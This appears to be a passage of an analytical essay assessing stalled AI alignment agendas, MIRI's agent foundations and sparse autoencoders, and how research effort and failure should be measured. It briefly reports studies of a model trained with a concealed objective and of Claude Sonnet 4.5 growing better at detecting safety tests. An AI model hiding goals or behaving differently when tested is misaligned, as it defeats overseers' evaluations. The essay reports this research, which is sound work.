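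When several groups work on an agenda and can all see the results, each has a reason to wait while others do the work. Cripps and colleagues find that the groups then do less than would be best for them collectively. In one equilibrium, where every group behaves the same way, they do no more work in total than a single group would have done alone. An agenda that five groups have dropped may therefore have been tested no more than if only one had tried it.

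## Two agendas scored: agent foundations and sparse autoencoders

Two alignment agendas have each lost the support of an organisation that once led work on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian charity, turned from agent foundations to other work, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. Only the sparse autoencoder agenda stalled after a direct test of what the idea was supposed to do, a difference that a list of stalled agendas would not show.

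### A mathematical theory of agents

Agent foundations is the search for a precise mathematics of agency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes the institute's goal as a theory of extremely reliable and robust designs for AI agents.

An AI system is part of the world it reasons about, but the usual models of an agent treat it as separate from its environment, with fixed channels for observation and action, like a chess player and a board. An agent inside the world can't hold a complete model of it, and other systems may predict the agent's choices by reading its code. Standard decision theory gives little guidance on how such an agent should reason. MIRI's researchers mostly studied simplified versions of these problems. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2015 that their guiding question was what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler.

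In one early result, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Although each proof seems to depend on the other, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both exist, so the programs cooperate. A program that always betrays cannot exploit either of them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

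Later work addressed the models themselves. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames make the boundary between agent and environment depend on how one divides up a situation, instead of assuming it from the start. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. All of this counts as core work under the coding rules for adherence, but the agenda has stalled by the standards of its own plan because none of the work yet gives engineers a method for aligning a capable system.

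### What MIRI spent, and on what

According to MIRI's 2024 account of its history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in the problem, then made agent foundations a main focus in 2013.

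The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give the institute's spending for each year since then. Pay in this table combines the filings' figures for executives and other staff.

| Year | Total spending ($ million) | Pay ($ million) | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Agent foundations |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.44 | Agent foundations |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 0.63 | Agent foundations |
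| 2016 | 1.76 | 0.95 | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 1.17 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 1.94 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 3.21 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 4.11 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 3.98 | Looking for new plans |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 3.54 | Looking for new plans |
| 2023 | 6.88 | 4.12 | Policy and communications |
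| 2024 | 6.51 | 4.31 | Policy and communications |

MIRI spent about $50 million over these twelve years, but only $5 million of it in the four years when agent foundations was its main research focus. Using the whole budget as the agenda's dose would therefore greatly overstate it.

Staff numbers are less complete. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees for 2022, and MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) appears to list 28 for 2024, counting everyone who worked there at any point in the year, in any job. For the agent foundations years, pay gives a rough estimate of staff time. MIRI paid its staff about $2.3 million from 2013 to 2016, and its three listed officers earned between $70,000 and $122,000 in 2016. If average pay was $60,000 to $90,000, the total paid for 26 to 39 person-years. If half to two thirds of those went into research, the agenda received 13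 to 26 person-years.

A smaller agent foundations team continued after 2016. MIRI doesn't give its size, but says the team stayed the same in 2021 and 2022 and that nobody tried to expand it. Assuming three to six researchers from 2017 to 2023 adds 21 to 42 person-years, bringing the total to 34 to 68. Half of those inputs are guesses, and the total excludes people elsewhere, such as the three or so working on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda in recent years.

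A shortage of money can't fully explain why the team was small after 2016. According to its filings, MIRI took in more than it spent every year from 2013 to 2018. In 2017 it raised $5.9 million and spent $2.1 million. In 2021 it raised $25.6 million and ended the year with net assets worth more than four years of spending. MIRI may not have found enough suitable people, or it may have preferred other work. Richard Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, argues that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, gave too much weight to prestige. By his figures, it gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and OpenAI $30 million. That may well have steered the field as a whole.

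### The research that "largely failed"

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the institute's largest research effort had "largely failed", which Soares explained as meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This effort, which began in 2017, was separate from agent foundations, so the announcement was not MIRI's verdict on that agenda. The effort tried to develop practical new foundations for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains today's neural networks.

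That work depended much more on programming. MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year for this reason, and its 2019 fundraising appeal says that donors had helped it double its alignment research team in two years. Most of the growth in the table is therefore a poor measure of the dose of agent foundations. Some of the growth wasn't spending on research. MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, and attributed most of the overrun to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

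Soares, who was running the research, did not know why the effort had failed. He named three possibilities: MIRI had carried it out badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the theory was flawed. An evaluator would want to tell these explanations apart. The work stopped partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive, which can justify stopping work even on a sound idea.

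Outsiders are in a worse position, because MIRI kept most of its research private by default and warned that its public work was unrepresentative. They can still code the public work. The 2020 update lists 19 write-ups by MIRI's own researchers and associates. Eight of these (42 percent) appear from their titles and descriptions to belong to agent foundations, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Another eight, by Evan Hubinger, are mostly about proposals such as debate and amplification. The other three, by Stuart Armstrong, are hard to place, and counting them all as agent foundations would raise the share to 58 percent. Either way, MIRI's output is a poor measure of work on agent foundations.

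### The 2024 change of strategy

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. In its 2024 strategy update, it made policy and communications its top priorities and hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. Its tax filing for 2024 describes the research programme as technical work in the service of AI governance.

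MIRI said it changed its priorities because it thought that alignment research of any kind was unlikely to succeed soon enough, and that the public and policymakers had become more receptive to its warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares also believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in a footnote to the update that research was still the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

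These judgements make agent foundations less worth working on now for anyone who shares MIRI's view of the deadline. They are weak evidence about whether there is a theory of agents to find, and they give no reason to prefer other agendas, since MIRI was about as pessimistic about those.

### The argument of 2026

Ngo's retrospective praised agent foundations as the one part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress, and its readers argued about this at length. One doubted that there could be good theories of intelligence like those of physics. This reader thought that intelligence was probably too complicated, so any such theory would have to rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that even studying human intelligence would be more relevant. Another replied that nobody had seriously tried to develop such a theory, and that the closest attempts, by MIRI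 and a few academics, involved a tiny effort compared with what had gone into optimising deep learning.

The reply and the doubt could both be right, since the reply is about dose and the doubt is about the idea. Even 68 person-years is about 2 percent of the field's cumulative total on McAleese's numbers, which supports the reply. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar basic assumptions. The commenter compared this to physicists searching for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted.

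But a small dose can't show that intelligence is simple enough for a theory. Ngo answered the doubt with historical examples. Before Newton, Darwin or Turing, hardly anyone could have imagined that such a simple theory could explain so much of the world, so a subject may look messy only because people don't yet understand it. He conceded that some fields do stay messy. His examples are also all successes, and a list of failed searches for grand theories would point the other way.

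Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, instead criticized MIRI's strategic judgement. He said that for years it had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and potentially just one philosopher. Ngo questioned whether that was still the plan in 2016, and said that in any case it would have failed gracefully, because the first step was to solve agent foundations. This dispute is about MIRI, and someone can think its plan for using the theory was reckless and still think the theory worth having.

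Supporters should worry most about an objection from someone who helped discover the result about cooperating programs. This commenter still loved the field but thought it had little connection to the AI systems companies are now building, and called it "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. If the commenter is right, more person-years would produce more theorems without advancing alignment. Ngo disagrees, and says he is excited about agent foundations specifically as a way to align systems built from neural networks. Neither side has much evidence yet, because hardly anyone has tried to apply the theory to such systems.

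Under the probability model for stalls, 34 to 68 person-years without a major result would lower confidence from 0.30 to between 0.18 and 0.23 if a sound idea typically needs 100 person-years, and would barely change it if a sound idea needs 1,000. For a theory on the scale its supporters describe, 1,000 seems more plausible. Some people are still willing to pay for more work. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* reports that the organisation Resolution offered Ngo a job doing agent foundations research, but later withdrew the offer over his political opinions.

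### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. At each layer, a language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers (3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B). A single number rarely means anything on its own. Models seem to store more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a direction that involves many of them.

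A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites the list of numbers, x, as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength f:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There may be tens of thousands or millions of directions, usually called features or latents, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

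loss = reconstruction error + c × feature activity

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x. The second penalises using many features at once, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty, so perhaps a hundred features are active for any fragment of text and the rest are zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

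The sparse autoencoder's loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that describing x with few features at a time will recover the concepts the model uses. One known failure is feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already encodes its first letter. Anyone relying on the first feature would think it detected all words starting with S until they found the exceptions.

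### The investment from 2023

Work on sparse autoencoders surged after two papers in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders found readable features in small language models, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In June OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

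Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15 percent of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. Academics and independent researchers could now study features without paying to extract them, so reach grew quickly.

It is less clear how many people worked on sparse autoencoders. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* estimates 30 to 60 FTEs for the approach that later replaced some of this work. If sparse autoencoders had a similar number of people in the 18 months before March 2025, the work received 45 to 90 person-years.

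### DeepMind's test against simple probes

By early 2025, DeepMind's team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported their findings that March in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and required the detector to work on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

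The task was a suitable test of the theory. An ordinary detector may rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, such as a typical phrasing. If sparse autoencoders find the model's real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of their features should be less prone to this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of detector. It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers have used linear probes for years, and these probes require only labelled examples and very little computing power.

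| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own activity | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, and unable to fit even the training examples |
| About 20 features | Fitted the training examples and similar new ones, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds |
| Features from autoencoders trained on chat data | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
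| Linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activity | Significantly worse than on the original, for unfamiliar kinds |

The chat result shows that training on the wrong kind of text doesn't fully explain the poor performance of DeepMind's autoencoders, because better training data helped but not enough. The last row is stronger evidence against the method. There the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept, not just a few features, and it still did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

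Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders. They had found the method fairly helpful for spotting flaws in datasets, but they no longer expected it to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

Other tests gave similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared detectors on 113 datasets under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. Adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. They also found that simple methods could match the autoencoders at spotting flawed datasets, which weakens the favourable part of DeepMind's result. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives at both, and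 the best way to steer the model was to ask it in the prompt.

These three confirmations are not fully independent. Two members of DeepMind's team co-authored the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and all three studies relied mainly on the Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a defect in that collection could affect every result.

### Replies from those who continued

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the best reply in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces features without labels, including some that nobody may have thought to check for. On this view, DeepMind's comparison was always likely to favour probes.

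Anthropic's researchers have some evidence for this use. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. Because the successful teams had several tools, the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders added. Later in 2025, Anthropic compared features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different points in its training and found that some of those that had grown most during safety tests represented fake or suspicious content. The model had become better at detecting tests, and when researchers suppressed such features, it misbehaved somewhat more.

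Anthropic also kept developing the method. *Circuit Tracing* uses a model related to the sparse autoencoder to track how features affect one another from layer to layer. Arb Research lists the paper among the company's main safety outputs for 2025.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is harder for the defenders to answer, because it bears on whether the features are real. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the features, though they accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data. On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and editing the model's behaviour. This comparison doesn't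 depend on the artificial data, which may be unlike the inside of a language model. It makes a readable feature much weaker evidence that an autoencoder has found one of the model's own concepts than people assumed in 2023.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, they would start from a specific safety problem, choose a task on which they could measure progress, and try the simplest method first. Most of the tools require few resources, such as probes and steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* gives detecting hidden goals as an example of their use.

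Some researchers still want the complete explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that the project was far from dead. His group had recently trained language models in which most connections are zero, so that the parts responsible for a simple behaviour are few enough to examine one by one. This differs from using sparse autoencoders to try to make sense of an ordinary model after training.

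The 30 to 60 people in pragmatic interpretability include many who might once have worked on sparse autoencoders, but most of their current work neither develops nor tests that method. Their person-years therefore shouldn't count toward its dose, and if DeepMind publishes no breakthrough with autoencoders over the next few years, that will be very weak evidence against the method.

### What each stall supports

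| Element | Agent foundations at MIRI, 2013–2023 | Sparse autoencoders, late 2023 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | High in the small team, low across MIRI's work as a whole | High |
| Dose | Low for a general theory: perhaps 34–68 person-years | High for the claim tested: perhaps 45–90 person-years, and a great deal of computing power |
| Quality | Moderate for published work, unknown for the rest | High |
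| Reach | Low: a few groups, many with shared assumptions | High, although the main tests used the same autoencoders |

The ratings are one reader's judgement, and the person-years overlap. The two agendas received about the same dose, but their stalls don't count equally because their claims need such different amounts of work. A general theory of agents could take many hundreds of person-years, with little to show along the way. Once a good set of autoencoders exists, a small team can find out in a few months whether they improve a detector.

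The team that ran the test had also built Gemma Scope, so it had good reason to hope the test would succeed. It used its own best autoencoders, tried to improve them when the first results were bad, and compared them with a strong alternative. There seems to be little room for a better implementation, short of a new kind of autoencoder. The result should therefore substantially lower confidence that current sparse autoencoders are the right tool for detecting a concept that people can already label. *AxBench* should similarly lower confidence that they are the right tool for steering.

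The result should lower confidence much less in using sparse autoencoders to find unexpected concepts, which DeepMind's main experiment did not test. It can't count against interpretability as a whole, because the linear probe that outperformed them is also an interpretability tool. The probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly from the model's internal activity.

A few people at MIRI worked for about a decade without producing a theory that engineers can use, which suggests only that such a theory is probably not easy to find. Whether one exists is nearly as open a question as it was in 2013. AI systems that can prove theorems might now greatly reduce the work in the mathematical part of the search, but much of agent foundations consists of working out which definitions to use, and AI agents still have a poor record on such questions.

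## When too little effort becomes an excuse

Supporters of agent foundations can fairly say that 68 person-years is too little to develop a general theory of agents. But they could say the same after 6,800 person-years, because nobody knows how much effort would be enough. Supporters of any idea can claim for the same reason that it was never properly tried. Measuring dose could make bad ideas harder to get rid of, by giving their supporters a credible-looking number to cite.

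In the earlier example of the probability model for stalls, a sound idea needs 100 person-years on average, and a stall of that length lowered confidence from 0.30 to 0.14. If a supporter then decides that a sound idea needs an average of 1,000, confidence goes back up to 0.28. If the stall reaches 1,000 person-years and the supporter raises the figure to 10,000, confidence is 0.28 again. A supporter who always uses the excuse that researchers have done only a tenth of the necessary work never has to go below 0.28, however long the stall lasts.

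The supporter in the example blames every stall only on the estimate of the problem's difficulty. Revising that estimate is legitimate when a problem turns out harder than expected, but a long stall should also count partly against the idea, even when the difficulty is uncertain.

### When effort falls because the idea is failing

The model also treats dose as independent of an idea's prospects. In practice, the people who know an agenda best may see it failing and leave, and funders who ask their advice may stop funding it. The agenda then ends with a low dose because it was failing, but an evaluator who looks only at the dose will excuse the failure as the result of too little effort.

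Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem with the number of sessions. In 1986 Howard, Kopta, Krause and Orlinsky combined 2,431 cases from 15 studies. According to *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies* (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019), patients in that analysis who had more sessions improved more, but each further session added less, and most of the improvement came by about the eighth. This looks like the response to a drug, with a best dose somewhere on the curve.

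Patients in ordinary practice don't receive a fixed number of sessions. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, studied 1,868 clients who had between 1 and 12 sessions and a planned ending. Among the 1,472 who started with symptoms above a clinical cut-off, 88 percent of those who came once improved by a reliable and clinically significant amount, compared with 62 percent of those who came twelve times. Barkham and colleagues suggest that clients stop once they feel well enough, so people who respond quickly have short treatments and people who respond slowly have long ones. On this explanation, the lower rate doesn't mean that the extra sessions made people worse.

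The evidence is mixed. *Duration of psychological therapy* found similar improvement rates at every length of treatment, which fits the idea that clients stop when they are well enough. But Robinson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of routine care and found consistent support for a curve like Howard's. Their review left out studies that assigned patients to treatments, which are best able to separate the two explanations. One such study, *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression* by Barkham, Rees and colleagues, used data from 212 depressed clients randomly assigned to 8 or 16 sessions, so a client's progress could not determine the planned length of treatment.

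Nobody assigns person-years to research agendas at random. Therapy patients tend to stop treatment early because they have improved, but researchers probably stop work on an idea early more often because it is failing than because it has succeeded. When that happens, the low dose is a result of the idea's weakness.

The effect can be large. In the model, about 280 of every 1,000 agendas that have each had 10 person-years without a major result are sound. Suppose the people working on them can see early signs that outsiders can't, and abandon 60 percent of the unsound agendas but only 20 percent of the sound ones. They abandon 488 agendas, of which 56 are sound, so confidence in an abandoned agenda should be 0.11. An evaluator who knew only the dose would put it at 0.28, which would be right if people had left for reasons unrelated to the ideas.

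### Other reasons for a low dose

An evaluator therefore needs to know why the effort stopped. Researchers may have moved to a more fashionable topic or wanted more money. The founder of Coordinal Research, a start-up that closed in 2026, put the market value of the work they were doing for free at close to $1 million a year.

Secrecy can make a dose look low when it isn't, as with MIRI's private research. It can also keep the dose low, because outsiders can't read the work and so can't contribute to it.

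People also change their minds about how dangerous AI is. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. MIRI's leaders moved away from research for nearly the opposite reason. A funder who saw only the departures could not tell the optimists from the pessimists, and neither group was saying that a particular idea had failed.

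In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, although people have put less effort into developing strategies than he had hoped. If failure were the main cause of low effort in this case, we would expect disappointing results.

| Why effort fell | What it suggests about the idea | What an evaluator could look for |
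|---|---|---|
| People close to the work saw it failing | Counts against it | Departures soon after bad results, and moves to rival agendas with the same aim |
| Fashion | Little | Unrelated agendas losing people at the same time |
| Higher pay elsewhere | Little | Moves to product teams |
| Secrecy | Nothing, because the dose is unknown | Few publications but a steady payroll |
| Changed beliefs about risk | Little about whether it works, more about whether it is worth doing | People leaving technical research altogether |

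These reasons are hard to separate in a single person. A researcher whose experiments keep failing will probably find a high salary more tempting, and may give the salary as the reason for leaving. A short note written at the time would be better evidence than a recollection years later, though still imperfect.

### Coordinal's two explanations

Coordinal shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations, even with a frank account of events. The start-up wanted to build a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would ask the platform to repeat a published result with some change, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiments and return a report with a record of their work.

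The founder began in autumn 2024 and parted from two successive co-founders. An investor put in $125,000 in 2025. In early 2026 the founder made a last push on the app and on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks for AI agents. A friend who tried the app in February couldn't work out how to use it. On RE-Bench, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 over about a month, with roughly $30,000 of computing, and six of the seven tasks reliably gave genuine results. The founder, by then burned out, decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considered a one-year budget of $1 million and declined it in April, citing too little research experience.

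On one reading, Coordinal had too small a dose. Its funding would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months, one person was doing about three jobs, and much of the time went to grant applications. If everyone worked full time, the effort totaled perhaps two and a half person-years, of which the push on RE-Bench took about a month. The founder suggests that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps people trying without letting them succeed.

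On the other reading, the dose was low because informed people judged the project correctly. Several funders turned it down. AI companies were building similar tools faster than an outside group could, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came to include features that Coordinal had built for itself. Newer models soon matched or beat the RE-Bench scores. The founder also admits to being distracted from the main goal of showing that automated safety research was possible. That is a problem of adherence, which more money might not have solved.

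The two readings mostly concern different claims. The closure is some evidence that a small outside company is a poor way to build such a platform, but hardly any evidence about whether AI agents can do safety research, which Chen and colleagues tested far more directly the same year. Even the RE-Bench result counts only as supporting work, because the tasks measure research engineering in general.

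When the $125,000 investment arrived in 2025, the founder could have settled more by writing a dated note of what benchmark score the money should produce and by when. The founder now thinks the benchmark work should have started six to ten months earlier.

### Everyone assigned, or only those who took the treatment

Medical researchers have to choose between the same questions when patients in a trial don't take their treatment. The standard approach, intention-to-treat analysis, compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the alternative, whatever they took. A per-protocol analysis compares only the people who followed the protocol.

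Leaving people out of an analysis can make an ineffective treatment look effective. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives an example in which 100 patients are due to have surgery and 100 are not. Thirty die in each group, so planning to operate made no difference. But 15 of those in the surgery group died before their operations. If an analyst drops them, deaths in that group fall to 15 out of 85, or 18 percent, and the surgery seems to save lives.

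The Coronary Drug Project had a subtler version of this problem. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts that 20.0 percent of patients assigned to the drug clofibrate died within five years, compared with 20.9 percent of those assigned to a placebo. About a third of each group took less than 80 percent of their pills, so people wondered whether the drug had worked for those who took it properly.

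Comparing patients who took their pills with those who didn't cannot answer that question by itself, because patients who took their placebo faithfully also survived better than those who didn't. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which better adherence to a placebo was associated with better outcomes even for car and workplace accidents. A placebo can't prevent car accidents, so the faithful takers must have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more careful. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that analysts can still adjust for such differences with good enough methods and data, but few research agendas have such data.

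An agenda that receives its full planned dose may have kept its staff and funding because its early results were good. If an evaluator compares fully funded agendas with underfunded ones, the difference in success will partly reflect which ideas were better from the start.

For a funder, comparing everyone assigned to a treatment is like asking whether backing an agenda will produce results given the resignations, delays and broken promises about chips that happen in practice. Measuring the effect on those who take the treatment is like asking whether the idea works when carried out. Superalignment did badly as a funded agenda but barely tested whether its idea works. Supporters of a stalled agenda often treat these two questions as one, arguing that the idea deserves more money because it would have worked if people had carried it out. That justifies more funding only if something has changed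 that makes proper delivery more likely.

### Adjusting for compliance

Statisticians have a way to estimate the effect on those who comply without simply comparing takers with non-takers:

effect among compliers = effect of assignment / difference in compliance

Compliers are people who take the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* starts from the fact that the overall effect of assignment is a weighted average of its effects on compliers and on everyone else. If assignment has no effect on everyone else, their part of the average is zero, so dividing the overall effect by the share of compliers gives the effect on compliers.

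In the Coronary Drug Project, assignment to clofibrate lowered mortality by 0.9 percentage points, and 66.5 percent of the clofibrate group took at least 80 percent of their pills. If nobody in the placebo group took the drug, the estimate adjusted for adherence is 0.9 / 0.665, or about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing also magnifies any error in the 0.9, and the calculation assumes that the drug had no effect on people who took less than 80 percent of their pills.

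For research, imagine a funder that picks 100 out of 200 agendas by lottery and backs them.

| | Backed | Not backed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas that received a full dose | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Agendas with a major result | 12% | 6% | 6 points |

Backing an agenda raises its chance of a major result by 6 percentage points. Among agendas that received a full dose rather than a partial one only because they were backed, the full dose raised that chance by 15 points (6 / 0.40). A funder deciding whether to run the programme again on the same terms should use the 6-point estimate. The 15-point estimate indicates what might be gained by fixing whatever kept half of the backed agendas from a full dose.

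The estimate rests on assumptions that *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* and *Instrumental variables for implementation science* set out, and real research funding violates most of them:

- Chance has to decide who gets the money. Funders choose the agendas they believe in, so backed agendas would differ from the others even without the money.
- The money may affect results only by providing the full dose. A grant also brings prestige, contacts and sometimes access to unreleased models, and half a dose may still produce something.
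- Backing one agenda must not affect another's results. Agendas hire from the same small pool of people and borrow each other's methods.
- Backing must never lower the dose. A large grant can turn a good researcher into a full-time manager, leaving less work on the central idea than before.

The formula also gives an average over many agendas. It can't be applied to a single stalled agenda, which has no comparison group. A funder with many borderline applications could meet the first condition by choosing among them by lottery, but major results are so rare that it might take hundreds of grants to learn much.

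### Writing down the test before the work

For a single agenda, the practical remedy is to agree on the test before anyone knows the result. The record below is for the invented agenda about detecting deception, and all its figures are invented too.

| Item | What the founders write before starting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Core components | The three kinds of work listed for the agenda earlier | Disowning a failed experiment as a side project |
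| Planned dose | Four FTE for three years, and 30,000 H100-hours | Claiming afterwards that the plan had been larger |
| Fair-trial dose | Eight person-years of core work | Raising the bar after each failure |
| Milestone | By four person-years, detectors catch 90 percent of known deception in small models | Endless preparation |
| Result that would count against the idea | By eight person-years, those detectors miss most known deception in at least three of four families of larger models | Treating every failure as a special case |
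| Reviews | An outsider checks the record at four and eight person-years of core work, and after three years in any case | Postponing judgement |

If the group has done only three person-years of core work after three years, the reviewer records the idea as untested. That verdict is neutral and doesn't entitle the founders to more money. They have to explain the shortfall and say what will be different next time. A second shortfall for the same reason should count against the plan, even though the idea remains untested.

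If the group reaches eight person-years and the detectors fail, the idea has failed the test that its founders chose. They may sincerely conclude that a fair trial needs twenty. The reviewer should then record both the failure and the new figure, and lower confidence in the idea because of the failure even while considering the new figure. The reviewer should also ask Lakatos's question of whether the revised idea predicts something new, because the case for twenty is much stronger if it does.

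Founders could protect themselves by naming an enormous fair-trial dose at the start, such as 1,000 person-years, but the funder would then know how much work an answer would take and could decline to fund it. A founder could hide this by first asking for eight person-years and raising the figure later.

Some founders of theoretical agendas may be unable to name any result that would count against their agenda. They can write that down too, so that the funder knows it is paying for exploration without a planned test. For existing agendas, old proposals and grant applications can serve as an imperfect record if their dates are clear.

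Evaluators should also examine successes as strictly as failures. Suppose two of ten agendas succeed and eight fail, and half of the successes and half of the failures had serious gaps in implementation. If an evaluator checks only the failures for gaps, four of them drop out as unfair tests, and the success rate rises from 20 percent to two out of six, or 33 percent. If the evaluator checks the successes too, one of them also drops out, and the rate returns to 20 percent, or one out of five. The invented group's jump in accuracy came from its extra training data, so it isn't evidence for the agenda, just as a failure of work outside the core components wouldn't be evidence against it.

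### The 1976 fusion plan

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of effort, which it called Logics, and tied each to the date of a demonstration fusion power plant.

| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total |
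| II | Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The plan specified the dose year by year and listed 21 areas of physics and engineering in which a demonstration plant would need progress. It also scheduled formal assessments of tokamaks (the doughnut-shaped machines that were the leading design) for 1979, magnetic mirrors for 1982 and other designs for 1985. Assessors would rate the physics and the engineering of each design as good, fair or poor, and the ratings would determine the next machine.

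It was weaker on what would count as failure. ERDA allowed for decisions to retreat or change approach, but none of the options in its tables ended in giving up. Two poor ratings for mirrors led to a reassessment, and poor physics for tokamaks led to another look in 1982. That may have been reasonable for a national programme with several competing designs, but it left no test that the overall idea could fail.

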